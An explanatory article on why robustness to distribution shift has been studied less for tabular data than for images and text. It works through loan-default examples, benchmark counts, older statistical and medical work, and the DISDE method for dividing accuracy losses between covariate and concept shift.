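# Why robustness to distribution shift is studied less for tabular data than for images and text

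## What is distribution shift, and what is tabular data?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. A model that predicts loan defaults well for last year's borrowers may predict them badly for next year's, and a model trained on one hospital's patients may fail at another hospital. Tabular data is data arranged in rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet or database table. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the most common forms of data in industry and science, with examples including bank transactions, credit histories, patient records and census data. Yet research on distribution shift has concentrated on images and text. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled a set of tabular prediction tasks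 with distribution shift because they believed nobody had thoroughly studied its effects on tabular data.

### Rows, features and labels

Each row of a table describes one case, such as a loan, a patient or a survey respondent. The columns hold features, which are facts about each case, and usually one column holds the label, which is the outcome to predict. For a lender, the features might be the applicant's income, the size of the loan, the type of job and the number of late payments over the past year, and the label is whether the borrower defaulted. A model learns from rows with a known label and then predicts the label for rows that lack one, such as new applications.

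Every pixel of a greyscale image encodes the same kind of quantity, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) points out, whereas a row of loan data can contain an amount in pounds, a job category and a count. The order of the columns also carries no information, so swapping the income and job columns loses nothing, while rearranging the pixels of a photograph destroys the picture. Real tables also tend to be noisy and have many missing values. *Deep Learning within Tabular Data* (2025) lists these properties among the reasons why methods from image and text research often fit tables poorly.

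Where a table's columns come from matters more for distribution shift than their type. A photograph records whatever light reached the sensor, and a sound recording keeps the speaker's hesitation along with the words, but a table holds measurements that somebody chose beforehand. Gardner and colleagues give the examples of a count of activities, which summarizes a stream of events, and a coded answer to a question, which summarizes the audio of the reply. The lender's "late payments in the past year: 2" similarly leaves out the dates, amounts and reasons. If the table has no column for the financial health of the applicant's employer, no model can use that information. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) suspect, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, that such missing columns explain much of the distribution shift in tables.

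### The assumption that new rows resemble old ones

A distribution here describes how often each combination of feature values and label occurs. Most of machine learning assumes that the training rows and the rows to predict come independently from the same distribution, a condition called IID (independent and identically distributed). *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 tables, notes that a fair test on randomly chosen rows requires only that the rows be exchangeable, meaning that reshuffling them between training and test would not change their joint distribution.

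The assumption justifies standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, which adjusts the model until its average error on the training rows is as small as possible. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that this average is used to estimate the error over the whole population. The estimate is good only if the training rows are a fair sample of the population the model will be used on.

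Standard training can produce several kinds of model. Boosted trees add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. The usual implementations are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. According to Qu and colleagues, boosted trees were the strongest predictors on tables for two decades. Neural networks pass the features through layers of adjustable weights and are the dominant models for images and text. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on very many tables. It predicts labels for the rows of a new table from labelled rows given as context, usually with no further training.

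In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) suspected that the assumption that training and future data come from the same distribution is wrong more often than right. One of his cases is a file of 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a major UK bank between 1993 and 1997, with 17 features for each. Hand built a classification rule on data from just before this period and left it unchanged. Its performance deteriorated over the following years, and because the rule's coefficients were fixed, the customers must have changed. Some of this deterioration is unavoidable in lending, because a model is already out of date when it is first used. According to *Comment*, a reply to Hand on credit scoring, loans go bad over an extended period, so a lender typically has to wait at least a year before it has enough outcomes to train on.

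Test rows are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training rows, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. For example, if a bank trains a model on a random 90% of its 1993 loans, the other 10% are an ID test set and its 1997 loans are an OOD test set.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for the features of a row and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) splits into two factors in either of two ways:

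p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

For the lender, p(x) is how common each kind of applicant is, and p(y|x) is how likely an applicant with given features is to default. In the other factorization, p(y) is the overall default rate, and p(x|y) is how common each kind of applicant is among defaulters and among repayers. The kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

- Covariate shift is a change in p(x). In the strict definition p(y|x) stays the same: different people apply, but each kind of person is as risky as before.
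- Label shift is a change in p(y). In the strict definition p(x|y) stays the same: defaults become more or less common, but defaulters look as they always did.
- Concept shift is a change in p(y|x): the same features now imply a different risk.

Researchers do not use these names consistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that some authors defined covariate shift by an unchanging p(y|x) and others by a changing one. They proposed using the term only for problems where the features cause the label, as in card fraud, and using label shift only where the label causes the features, as when a disease causes symptoms. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call label shift by the older term "prior probability shift" and list seven other names. Liu and colleagues write X-shift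 for a change in p(x) and Y|X-shift for a change in p(y|x). Gardner and colleagues apply the three terms to any change in p(x), p(y) or p(y|x), even if the others also change, and acknowledge in a footnote that this is a looser use of the terms.

Any method for handling distribution shift has to assume that something stays fixed. Suppose next year's loan applicants have exactly the same features as this year's, but everyone who would have repaid now defaults, and everyone who would have defaulted now repays. The new applications would look the same as in an ordinary year, so no method could prepare for the change from the features alone. *Environment and Distribution Shift* makes this argument with cats that become dogs overnight, and concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without assumptions about how the old and new distributions relate.

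### One loan table, three shifts

An invented lender has 1,000 past loans and a single feature, whether the applicant had a late payment on file. Of the 300 applicants with a late payment, 180 defaulted (60%). Of the 700 without one, 70 did (10%). Standard training on this table gives a rule that predicts default for anyone with a late payment and repayment for everyone else. The rule is right about the 180 defaulters with a late payment and the 630 applicants without one who repaid, so its accuracy is 81%. The overall default rate is 25%, set well above the 8.86% of bad loans in Hand's file to keep the arithmetic simple.

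The default rate could rise to 40% through any of three kinds of shift. In the covariate-shift case, the lender starts advertising to people with patchy credit, and the share of applicants with a late payment doubles to 60%. In the label-shift case, the lender applies its rule to a file into which a clerk, to save work, copied every defaulted loan but only every second repaid one, leaving 250 defaults and 375 repaid loans. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give such uneven sampling, for reasons of cost, as a typical cause of shift. In the concept-shift case, a large local employer closes. The same people apply with the same credit files, but more of them default, and the table has no column for the closure.

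| | Training table | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a late payment, p(x) | 30% | 60% | 38% | 30% |
| Default rate among them | 60% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Default rate among the rest | 10% | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| Overall default rate, p(y) | 25% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Defaulters with a late payment | 72% | 90% | 72% | 56% |
| Repayers with a late payment | 16% | 40% | 16% | 13% |
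| Accuracy of the original rule | 81% | 72% | 79% | 75% |

A manager who tracked only the default rate could not tell these cases apart, though the rule loses nine points of accuracy in one and two in another. González and colleagues warn that not every change in p(y) is label shift. In the covariate column, for example, the default rate rose, but so did the share of defaulters with a late payment, from 72% to 90%. González and colleagues also note that label shift changes p(y|x). In the label shift case, the default rate among late payers went from 60% to 75% although nothing happened to any borrower, because Bayes' rule gives p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), or 0.72 × 0.40 / 0.384. An analyst who sorts every change into X-shift and Y|X-shift will therefore split a label shift between the two.

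Real shifts are seldom of just one kind. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought simultaneous changes in p(x) and p(y|x) were rarer than shifts of a single kind, and considered them impossible to solve. Gardner and colleagues hold that almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of all three kinds, and measurements by Liu and colleagues support this view. When Liu and colleagues applied models of public health-insurance coverage trained on Nebraska data to Louisiana, accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points. They attributed 62% of the loss to a change in p(y|x) and the rest to a change in p(x).

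Mixtures can arise when the proportions of hidden groups change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes sub-population shift, in which the proportions of groups in the data change but the distribution within each group stays the same. If the lender's file has a column for the group, such as salaried or self-employed, this change is purely covariate shift. Without that column, the same change can appear as concept shift, because applicants with identical remaining features now come more often from the riskier group.

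### The shift gap

The usual measure of the damage is the shift gap, which Gardner and colleagues define for one fixed model as

shift gap = accuracy on OOD test rows − accuracy on ID test rows

with both accuracies measured on rows that played no part in training. For the lender's rule under covariate shift it is 72% − 81% = −9 percentage points. A negative gap is a loss.

The loss can be larger on a real loan table. One of Gardner and colleagues' tasks is to predict whether customers will repay a home equity line of credit, a loan secured on a house. They split borrowers into ID and OOD groups using an outside estimate of credit risk, and the best tuned boosted-tree model had a gap of −22.58 points. *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* (2026), which reuses the table with 2,220 training rows and 6,914 OOD rows, classifies the shift as label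 shift because the repayment rate differs so much between the two groups. This is true in the loose sense but doubtful in the strict sense, since dividing borrowers by risk almost certainly changes the characteristics of defaulters as well as how many there are.

A performance gap can mean that the model no longer suits the data, or only that the new rows are harder to predict. In all the shifted tables above, late payers are still more likely than not to default and other borrowers are not, so a lender that retrained on the new data would get the same rule. The whole gap therefore comes from rows that are harder to predict. Liu and colleagues separate the two causes with relative regret, which is the old model's error on the new data divided by the error of the best model of the same type for that data, minus one. It is zero in all three cases.

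The meaning of the label can also change. Hand notes that lenders commonly count a customer as defaulting after three months in arrears, and that four months might be better if economic conditions changed. Suppose the switch cuts the default rate to 40% among late payers and 5% among the rest. The old rule now scores 78.5%, a drop of only 2.5 points. But predicting repayment for everybody would score 84.5%, so the old rule's error is 21.5% when 15.5% is attainable, a relative regret of 39%. The old rule therefore needs replacing, whereas under covariate shift it lost nine points and was still the best available.

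### Robustness

A model is robust to distribution shift to the extent that its performance holds up on OOD rows. Both its OOD accuracy and the gap between its in-distribution and OOD accuracy matter, because a useless model can have a small gap. A coin toss, for example, is right about half the time on any table with two outcomes, so its gap is zero. Robust-learning methods are training methods that aim to maintain performance under shift, rather than only minimising average training error.

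In machine learning, "robustness" also means resistance to inputs crafted to deceive a model. González and colleagues describe the standard case, in which images are altered too slightly for the human eye to notice in order to fool a neural network. The loan equivalent would be an applicant who works out which entry on the form to change to turn a refusal into an approval. Distribution shift can happen without an adversary, such as when an employer closes or the bank changes its advertising. The two can overlap, however. *Environment and Distribution Shift* imagines a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender bases decisions on footwear, all applicants start wearing Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy. Each applicant is gaming the model, but the result is a concept shift across the whole population, caused by the lender's own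 decisions.

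## Has robustness really been studied less for tables?

The claim that tables have been neglected comes mostly from people who build tools for them. In the doctoral dissertation *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data*, Gardner (2024) wrote that tabular modelling had received far less attention than AI for images, language and audio. In *Wild-Tab*, Kolesnikov (2023) called the study of out-of-distribution performance on tables nascent. A count of published papers could check the claim, but nobody seems to have made one.

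Benchmarks are easier to count. A benchmark is a fixed collection of datasets, each with a prescribed split into training and test rows, on which researchers compare methods. New training methods tend to follow the available benchmarks, so the benchmarks' contents are a fair guide to where researchers put their effort.

### What the main shift benchmarks contain

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collected ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use, such as a change of hospital or camera. Six consist of images, two of text, one of computer code and one of molecules represented as graphs, and none is tabular. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) released DomainBed, a test suite of seven image classification datasets. The largest comparison of the period also used images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*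 (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) tested 204 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) came closest to including a table. Four of its five datasets are yearbook portraits, satellite images, news headlines and titles of scientific papers. The fifth comes from hospital records, with one row per admission. But the input is a sequence of diagnosis and treatment codes that varies in length from patient to patient and has no fixed columns, so it looks more like a sentence than a spreadsheet. At most one of the 22 datasets in WILDS, DomainBed and Wild-Time is a table.

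Yao and colleagues and Koh and colleagues both considered tables when selecting datasets. Yao and colleagues tried a weather table with 123 measurements per row, using it to predict the level of precipitation. They trained on October 2018 to April 2019 and tested on the following four months. Accuracy was 46.1%, against 47.6% when they mixed the months, and they dropped the table because they wanted datasets with a clear drop in performance. Koh and colleagues tried records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. A model predicting who really had one did much worse for some racial groups and places than for others. But training a separate model for the worst-served groups did not help, so Koh and colleagues concluded that the cause was noisier rows, not shift. In the terms of the loan example, the relative regret was close to zero.

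Koh and colleagues also rejected driving scenes and several kinds of product review because the drop was too small, so neither decision shows bias against tables. The rejections also don't show that tables are immune to shift, because the size of a drop depends heavily on how the benchmark builder divides the rows. Kolesnikov used weather data from the same source but held out whole climate types as well as later dates, and the average error of temperature forecasts rose from 1.35 to 1.74 degrees. The two experiments used different models to predict different things, so the comparison is loose. I would still not conclude much from a single table on which performance barely changed between spring and summer.

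### The tabular benchmarks since 2021

The tabular benchmarks start with *Shifts*, which Malinin, Band and colleagues released in 2021. One of its three tasks used a table, the weather data just described. Their *Shifts 2.0* (2022) had five tasks and added a second table, on the power consumption of cargo ships. Also in 2021, Ding, Hardt and colleagues published *Retiring Adult*, a set of prediction tasks built from US census survey data. They meant it for research on fairness, but each row includes a state and a year, so researchers on shift soon adopted it.

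Three benchmarks followed in 2023. TableShift, by Gardner and colleagues, has 15 tasks, each with a yes-or-no label. WhyShift, by Liu and colleagues, has five tables and compares 86,000 model configurations on them. Wild-Tab has three tables, each with a numeric label, all from the Shifts project. In 2024, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues added TabReD, which has eight tables from industrial applications, with test rows from later dates than the training rows.

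The two most recent benchmarks are less clearly about distribution shift. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) removed columns from 12 tables at test time, as happens when a sensor fails. They call this feature shift and treat it as a separate problem from distribution shift. BeyondArena, the 142-table benchmark that *Beyond IID* introduced in 2026, mixes random splits with temporal and grouped ones, so only some of its tables test for shift.

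| Benchmark | Year | Datasets | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | 2020 | 7 | 0 |
| WILDS | 2020 | 10 | 0 |
| Shifts | 2021 | 3 | 1 |
| Shifts 2.0 | 2022 | 5 | 2 |
| Wild-Time | 2022 | 5 | 0, or 1 with the hospital codes |
| TableShift | 2023 | 15 | 15 |
| WhyShift | 2023 | 5 | 5 |
| Wild-Tab | 2023 | 3 | 3, all from Shifts |
| TabReD | 2024 | 8 | 8 |
| TabFSBench | 2025 | 12 | 12, with missing columns |
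| BeyondArena | 2026 | 142 | 142, some with random splits |

The later rows make the data look more varied than it is. TableShift's 15 tasks come from ten sources, but four of the tasks come from just one, the American Community Survey run by the US Census Bureau. Three of WhyShift's five tables come from the same survey. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) reports tests on 7,650 shifts, far more than any of the image benchmarks has, but they all come from three tasks built on that survey. The total matches training on each of 51 places and testing on the other 50, for each of the three tasks.

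Still, researchers are using the benchmarks. *LimiX* (2025) tests a model for structured data on ten of the TableShift datasets, and *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) adapts a tabular foundation model to shifts over time. In 2023, Gardner and colleagues found no benchmark suite for distribution shift in tables. By 2025, Cheng and colleagues wrote that earlier research on changing tables had concentrated on distribution shift and neglected missing columns.

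Methods for tabular data lagged along with datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a hundred articles from a decade of work on domain generalization, which means training on several sources to do well on an unseen one. Gardner and colleagues tested six such methods on tables in 2023, and knew of no earlier application to tables for many of them.

### Four reasons offered in 2023

Gardner and colleagues list four ways tables differ from images, text and audio. Each could explain why research on robustness started late for tables, but only with a further assumption.

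- **No agreed best model.** For tables, unlike images and text, researchers still argue over whether neural networks beat boosted trees. This would explain neglect if robust-learning methods fit one kind of model and not the other, or if researchers were waiting for a winner.
- **Engineered features.** Earlier work on shift dealt with raw signals, not with features that somebody had already extracted. For this to matter, shifts in extracted features would have to be different in kind.
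- **Preprocessing.** Tables need their own preparation, such as encoding categories and filling gaps, and few people understand how much these choices affect results. They would have to affect results enough to muddy a comparison between methods.
- **Data that is hard to get.** Many tables describe people, so nobody can scrape them from the internet in bulk as they can photographs and text. The explanation holds if suitable tables really were out of reach.

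Of the four, Gardner and colleagues present only the shortage of data as something that made the work harder. They raised the first three mainly to argue that findings from images and text might not carry over to tables, which would make the lack of research more worrying. Claiming that those three also caused the neglect would need separate evidence.

Kolesnikov suggested two more obstacles: there were no pretrained models for tables, and no good equivalent of data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples, such as cropped or recoloured photographs). Pretrained models for tables have since appeared.

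### Older work on shifting tables

The count so far covers one community. *Beyond IID* notes that other researchers had worked on tables with non-random structure for decades before developers of neural networks for tables noticed the gap in their own benchmarks. Much of that work is about distribution shift under other names.

Economists met the problem as sample selection. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, considered wages, which a survey records only for people who have jobs. Suppose a woman's wage is y = xβ + u, where x holds her features and u is everything else that affects pay, and suppose she works only if zγ + v > 0, where z holds features that affect the decision and v is everything else. If u and v follow a joint normal distribution and v has variance 1, the average wage among women who work is

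E[y | x, z, working] = xβ + c · λ(zγ), with λ(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t)

Here c is the covariance of u and v, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the unrecorded factors that lead a woman to take a job also raise her pay, c is positive, and a regression on working women alone overstates what the others would earn. Heckman's method uses data on all the women to estimate who works, then computes λ for each worker and adds it to the wage regression as an extra column. In terms of distribution shift, the training rows are working women, the target is all women, and p(y|x) differs between the two groups. Lenders have the same problem, since they see repayment only for the applicants they accepted.

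Statisticians worked on changes in p(x). Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving Predictive Inference under Covariate Shift by Weighting the Log-Likelihood Function*, proposed counting each training row in proportion to

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

In the covariate-shift version of the loan table, the share of applicants with a late payment rose from 30% to 60%. Each late payer in the old file gets a weight of 0.60/0.30 = 2, and everyone else gets 0.40/0.70 = 0.57. The reweighted file has a default rate of 40%, the same as among the new applicants. But the best rule stays the same, so weighting doesn't help. This agrees with Shimodaira's theory, in which weighting helps in large samples when the model is too simple to fit the true relationship, and unweighted training is best when the model has the right form.

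Hand's file of bank loans came from credit scoring, where researchers called the change in such data population drift. Computer scientists studying data streams, where rows arrive one after another, used the term concept drift. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) describes a program that learns from a window of recent rows, shrinks the window when accuracy falls, and stores old rules in case earlier conditions return. A standard test in data stream research is to predict whether the price of electricity will rise or fall, using a table of 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales market. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues used the same table in TabFSBench to study missing columns.

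### External validation in medicine

Medical researchers have a standard test for distribution shift, called external validation, in which they run a finished model on patients from another place or time. The best-known recent example tested a model from Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals. The model uses those records to score each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis.

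They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that did. It caught only 183 cases of sepsis in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics.

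This is a tabular model failing in a new setting, on a scale that matters to patients. The study does not show how much of the failure is due to distribution shift. Michigan's patients may differ from those Epic trained on, but Wong and colleagues also used their own definition of sepsis, and Epic's figures may have been too favourable from the start. External validation tests whether a hospital should trust a model, and the hospital can act on the result without knowing the cause.

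Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) went further towards identifying the cause in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*. They built 1,010 prediction tasks, covering 242 health outcomes, from claims filed between 2015 and 2020. A task counted as shifted if a model from an earlier period was no longer the best available for the later one, which is close to testing whether relative regret is above zero. By this test, 9.7% of the tasks had shifted for the population as a whole, and 93.0% had shifted for at least one sub-population. The second figure is high partly because one affected group is enough for a task to count, but the gap shows that checking only overall accuracy can miss shifts within sub-populations. The study also covers more tasks than any benchmark in the table above, and it came out in the same year as TableShift.

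### Why this work stayed apart

Domain generalization, a field that later focused on images, used tabular data near its start. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trace the field to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues, and Koh and colleagues list the data in that paper as flow cytometry. A flow cytometer measures several properties of each cell in a blood sample, which produces a table with one row per cell. Koh and colleagues say that such early datasets fell out of use partly because they are much smaller than modern ones.

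The evidence is strongest for differences in goals, because they appear in the problem definitions. In domain generalization, the learner gets labelled data from several training sources and no data from the test source. Gardner and colleagues adopt the same rule for TableShift. Shimodaira's weights break it, because computing them requires feature values from the new population. A drift method that keeps learning from arriving rows also needs the labels for those rows. Heckman wanted correct coefficients for a whole population, and external validation evaluates a model without producing a new training method. Hardly any of the older work, however good, could have been entered in the WILDS or DomainBed benchmarks.

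The selection rules for benchmarks had a similar effect. Koh and colleagues required what they call leverage, meaning that the training data must contain something a method could use to learn to handle the shift, typically several distinct sources. They doubted that many medical shifts qualify. When a hospital abruptly changes how it carries out a procedure, the old records give no indication of the new relationship between features and outcome. Even in TableShift, which Gardner and colleagues designed for tables, only 10 of the 15 tasks have more than one training source.

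Private data explains part of the separation. Koh and colleagues point to medical privacy laws and to public criminal justice datasets with only a few thousand rows. Hand's loans belonged to a bank, and Epic's model is proprietary. But privacy cannot be the whole explanation, because the American Community Survey and the electricity records were public long before 2021, and anyone could have split both by date and the survey by state as well.

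An organisation that can retrain its model every month has less need for one that stays accurate for years, and Yao and colleagues describe frequent updating as standard practice in machine-learning development. Much of the research on tables is based on the assumption that models will be retrained. Widmer and Kubat's program is a way of retraining, and the test used by Ji, Alaa and Sontag in effect checks whether a new model would beat the old one. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes an alarm that warns when a model in use has started to make more errors, leaving people to decide how to respond. In one experiment, the researchers trained a separate income model for each US state and Puerto Rico on 2014 census data, then monitored each model on the other 50 over five years.

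Retraining also takes less computation for tables, since boosted trees train quickly, and Gardner's dissertation found that they need less computation to train than robust methods. This might explain why retraining became more common for tables than for large image networks. The explanation is only plausible, though, because there seems to be no survey of practitioners on whether they skipped robust methods because they could retrain, and no study comparing how often people retrain tabular and image models.

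Retraining doesn't settle the robustness question, because it needs outcomes from the new data, and a lender gets those late. It also suits change over time better than a move to a new place, since a hospital that adopts a model built elsewhere has nothing to retrain it on unless it has kept and labelled its own patient data. In the concept-shift example, where a local employer closes, the lender must either accept losses until enough loans have gone bad to retrain on or use a model that the closure doesn't much affect.

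### The premise in a more exact form

Researchers have done less work for tables than for images and text on how to train a model so that it stays accurate in a place or period from which it had no training data. From 2020 to 2022, the benchmarks machine-learning researchers used to compare methods for training robust models held almost no tables. By then, economists, statisticians, lenders and medical researchers had already long studied how tables shift and what to do afterwards. Work on the training question began about three years later for tables than for images and text, and tables have had their own benchmarks since 2023.

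## How do engineered features change the kind of shift?

Engineered features could explain why robustness research on tables started late only if shifts in these features differ in kind from shifts in pixels or words. One reason they would differ is missing columns, which Liu and colleagues blame for much of the shift in tables. When a factor that affects the outcome changes but isn't recorded in any column, rows that look the same as before start to have different outcomes. This is concept shift. Liu and colleagues argue that existing shift benchmarks test only covariate shift.

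### How a missing column causes concept shift

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income but not the unemployment rate where the applicant lives. Among applicants with one particular income, 40% default where unemployment is high and 10% where it is low. If 20% of these applicants live in high-unemployment areas, their overall default rate is

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16

After a recession 80% of them live in such areas, and the rate becomes

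0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

The risk at the same recorded income has more than doubled, although unemployment affects borrowers exactly as it did before. With u for the missing cause, the general formula is

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, u) p(u|x), summed over the values of u

The recession changed p(u|x) but not p(y|x, u). As with the salaried and self-employed borrowers earlier, adding a column for the hidden group u would make the shift caused by the recession a covariate shift.

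Summarizing has the same effect as leaving a column out. A borrower who missed two payments during a strike and one who misses payments every year can have the same count of late payments, and the mix of these borrowers among people with that count can change.

Image classification is different because a person usually assigns the label by looking at the picture, so everything they used is in the pixels. The same picture should therefore get the same label in any country or year, unless the labelling is careless. A loan default happens later, and nobody can read it off the application form. Liu and colleagues make the same argument for text. They call the explanation a conjecture, and they measured shifts only in tables, so their results can't confirm the part about images. How the label arises probably matters more than the type of data. If the label for a chest X-ray is whether the patient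 died within a year, the image omits much of what decides the outcome, just as a table would.

### Dividing a loss of accuracy between the two kinds of shift

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to divide a loss of accuracy between covariate shift and concept shift. In one example, they trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people have a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The drop may be due to covariate shift, if Maryland has more people whose employment is hard to predict, or to concept shift, if people with the same characteristics have different chances of having a job in the two states. p(y|x) can be compared directly only for kinds of people who are reasonably common in both states.

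Call the training population P and the new population Q. The method, named DISDE, has four steps.

1. Train a second classifier to guess from the features alone whether a row comes from P or Q.
2. Use its guesses as weights. With equal numbers of rows from each population, a row from P gets a weight proportional to the estimated probability that it came from Q, and a row from Q gets the reverse. Rows typical of only one population then count for little, and both weighted sets have the same mix of features. This mix is the shared distribution S, with density proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).
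3. Measure the original model's error on both weighted sets. The features have the same distribution in each, so any difference comes from a change in p(y|x).
4. Attribute the rest of the loss, from P to S and from S to Q, to covariate shift.

To show the arithmetic, suppose the recession example also includes higher earners, who default half as often as lower earners. Their default rate is 20% in high-unemployment areas and 5% elsewhere, so their overall rate rises from 8% to 17%. Suppose also that the share of lower earners among applicants rises from 40% to 60%. The formula for S then gives equal numbers of lower and higher earners. The lender's model predicts that everybody will repay, so its error rate is the default rate.

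| Mix of applicants (lower : higher income) | Default rates (lower, higher) | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Old, 40 : 60 | Old, 16% and 8% | 11.2% |
| Shared, 50 : 50 | Old, 16% and 8% | 12.0% |
| Shared, 50 : 50 | New, 34% and 17% | 25.5% |
| New, 60 : 40 | New, 34% and 17% | 27.2% |

The error rises by 16 points. The middle step, where only the default rates change, accounts for 13.5 of them, so DISDE attributes 84% of the increase to concept shift. If the table had a column for local unemployment, DISDE would attribute all 16 points to covariate shift, because each of the four kinds of applicant defaults as often as before.

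Cai and colleagues suggest a different response to each part. If the new population has more of the hard cases already in the training data, the modeller can retrain with more weight on those rows. If p(y|x) has changed, the modeller may need new columns or labelled rows from the new population. If the new population contains kinds of people who were rare in training, the modeller can target them in a survey.

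However, a large concept-shift share doesn't show that the model needs replacing. In the example, relative regret is zero because every default rate stays below 50%. DISDE also has no old p(y|x) to compare with for rows that occur only in the new population, and it counts losses there as covariate shift whatever their cause. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing definition of a change in p(y|x) fails when the two populations cover different feature values, and proposes a replacement that analysts can estimate from samples. The choice of shared distribution seems to matter less, since Cai and colleagues tried others and reached much the same conclusions.

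### How much of the loss is concept shift?

Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to the five tables in WhyShift. Three come from the American Community Survey and are used to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. The other two cover taxi rides in four cities and traffic accidents in 14 US states. For each pair of populations, they ran 200 configurations of each of 22 methods, including plain models, tree ensembles, distributionally robust optimization, and techniques for unbalanced or unfair data. They picked the best configuration on validation rows from the training population, and used DISDE to divide up the losses of the best XGBoost model.

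They chose seven pairs to illustrate the range:

| Prediction | Trained on → tested on | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income of $50,000 or more | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
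| Severe accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York State, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income of $50,000 or more | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last row is a check on the method. Liu and colleagues created that shift themselves within a single state, drawing 80% of the training data from one age group and 80% of the test data from the other. They expected almost pure covariate shift, and the DISDE results matched that expectation.

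To see how common concept shift is, they looked at 169 pairs. Their introduction attributes 80% of the large losses (those above eight points) mainly to concept shift. The body of the paper gives 87.2% for a concept-shift share above 50% and 70.2% for a share above 60%, so the introduction's figure would fit a cut-off between the two. Both passages describe all 169 pairs as having large losses, but according to an appendix, 169 is the total before any selection. The arithmetic supports the appendix, since no whole number out of 169 rounds to 87.2%. The smallest total that fits both percentages is 47 pairs, with 41 above the first cut-off and 33 above the second.

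All three percentages support the view that when a model loses a lot of accuracy on these tables, concept shift usually accounts for the larger part of the loss. The evidence is narrower than the total of 169 pairs suggests, though, because 153 of them come from the American Community Survey, and 150 of those use training data from just three states, California, Mississippi and Nebraska.

The way researchers divide a table matters too. Liu and colleagues also took familiar tables such as Adult, a census income file, and trained a model on the largest demographic group (for instance, white men) and tested it on the smallest (non-white women). Relative regret was small. It was much larger when the training and test rows came from different places, so not every split of a table produces concept shift. Gardner and colleagues found that losses in TableShift correlated with changes in the proportion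 of each label. The two findings are compatible because a label shift also changes p(y|x).

### Finding the missing column

If a missing column causes concept shift, adding it should reduce the loss. Liu and colleagues tried this for income prediction in California and Puerto Rico. They trained one model on reweighted Californian rows and another on reweighted Puerto Rican rows, then fitted a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagreed. The tree picked out college-educated people in jobs such as management, finance, law and education. They guessed that language was involved, since these jobs need communication and most Puerto Ricans speak Spanish. The income table had no column for English proficiency, but the survey it was drawn from did.

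Adding the column cut XGBoost's accuracy loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same column made no significant difference for a model trained on California data and tested on South Dakota data, so a column that helps with one shift may not help with another.

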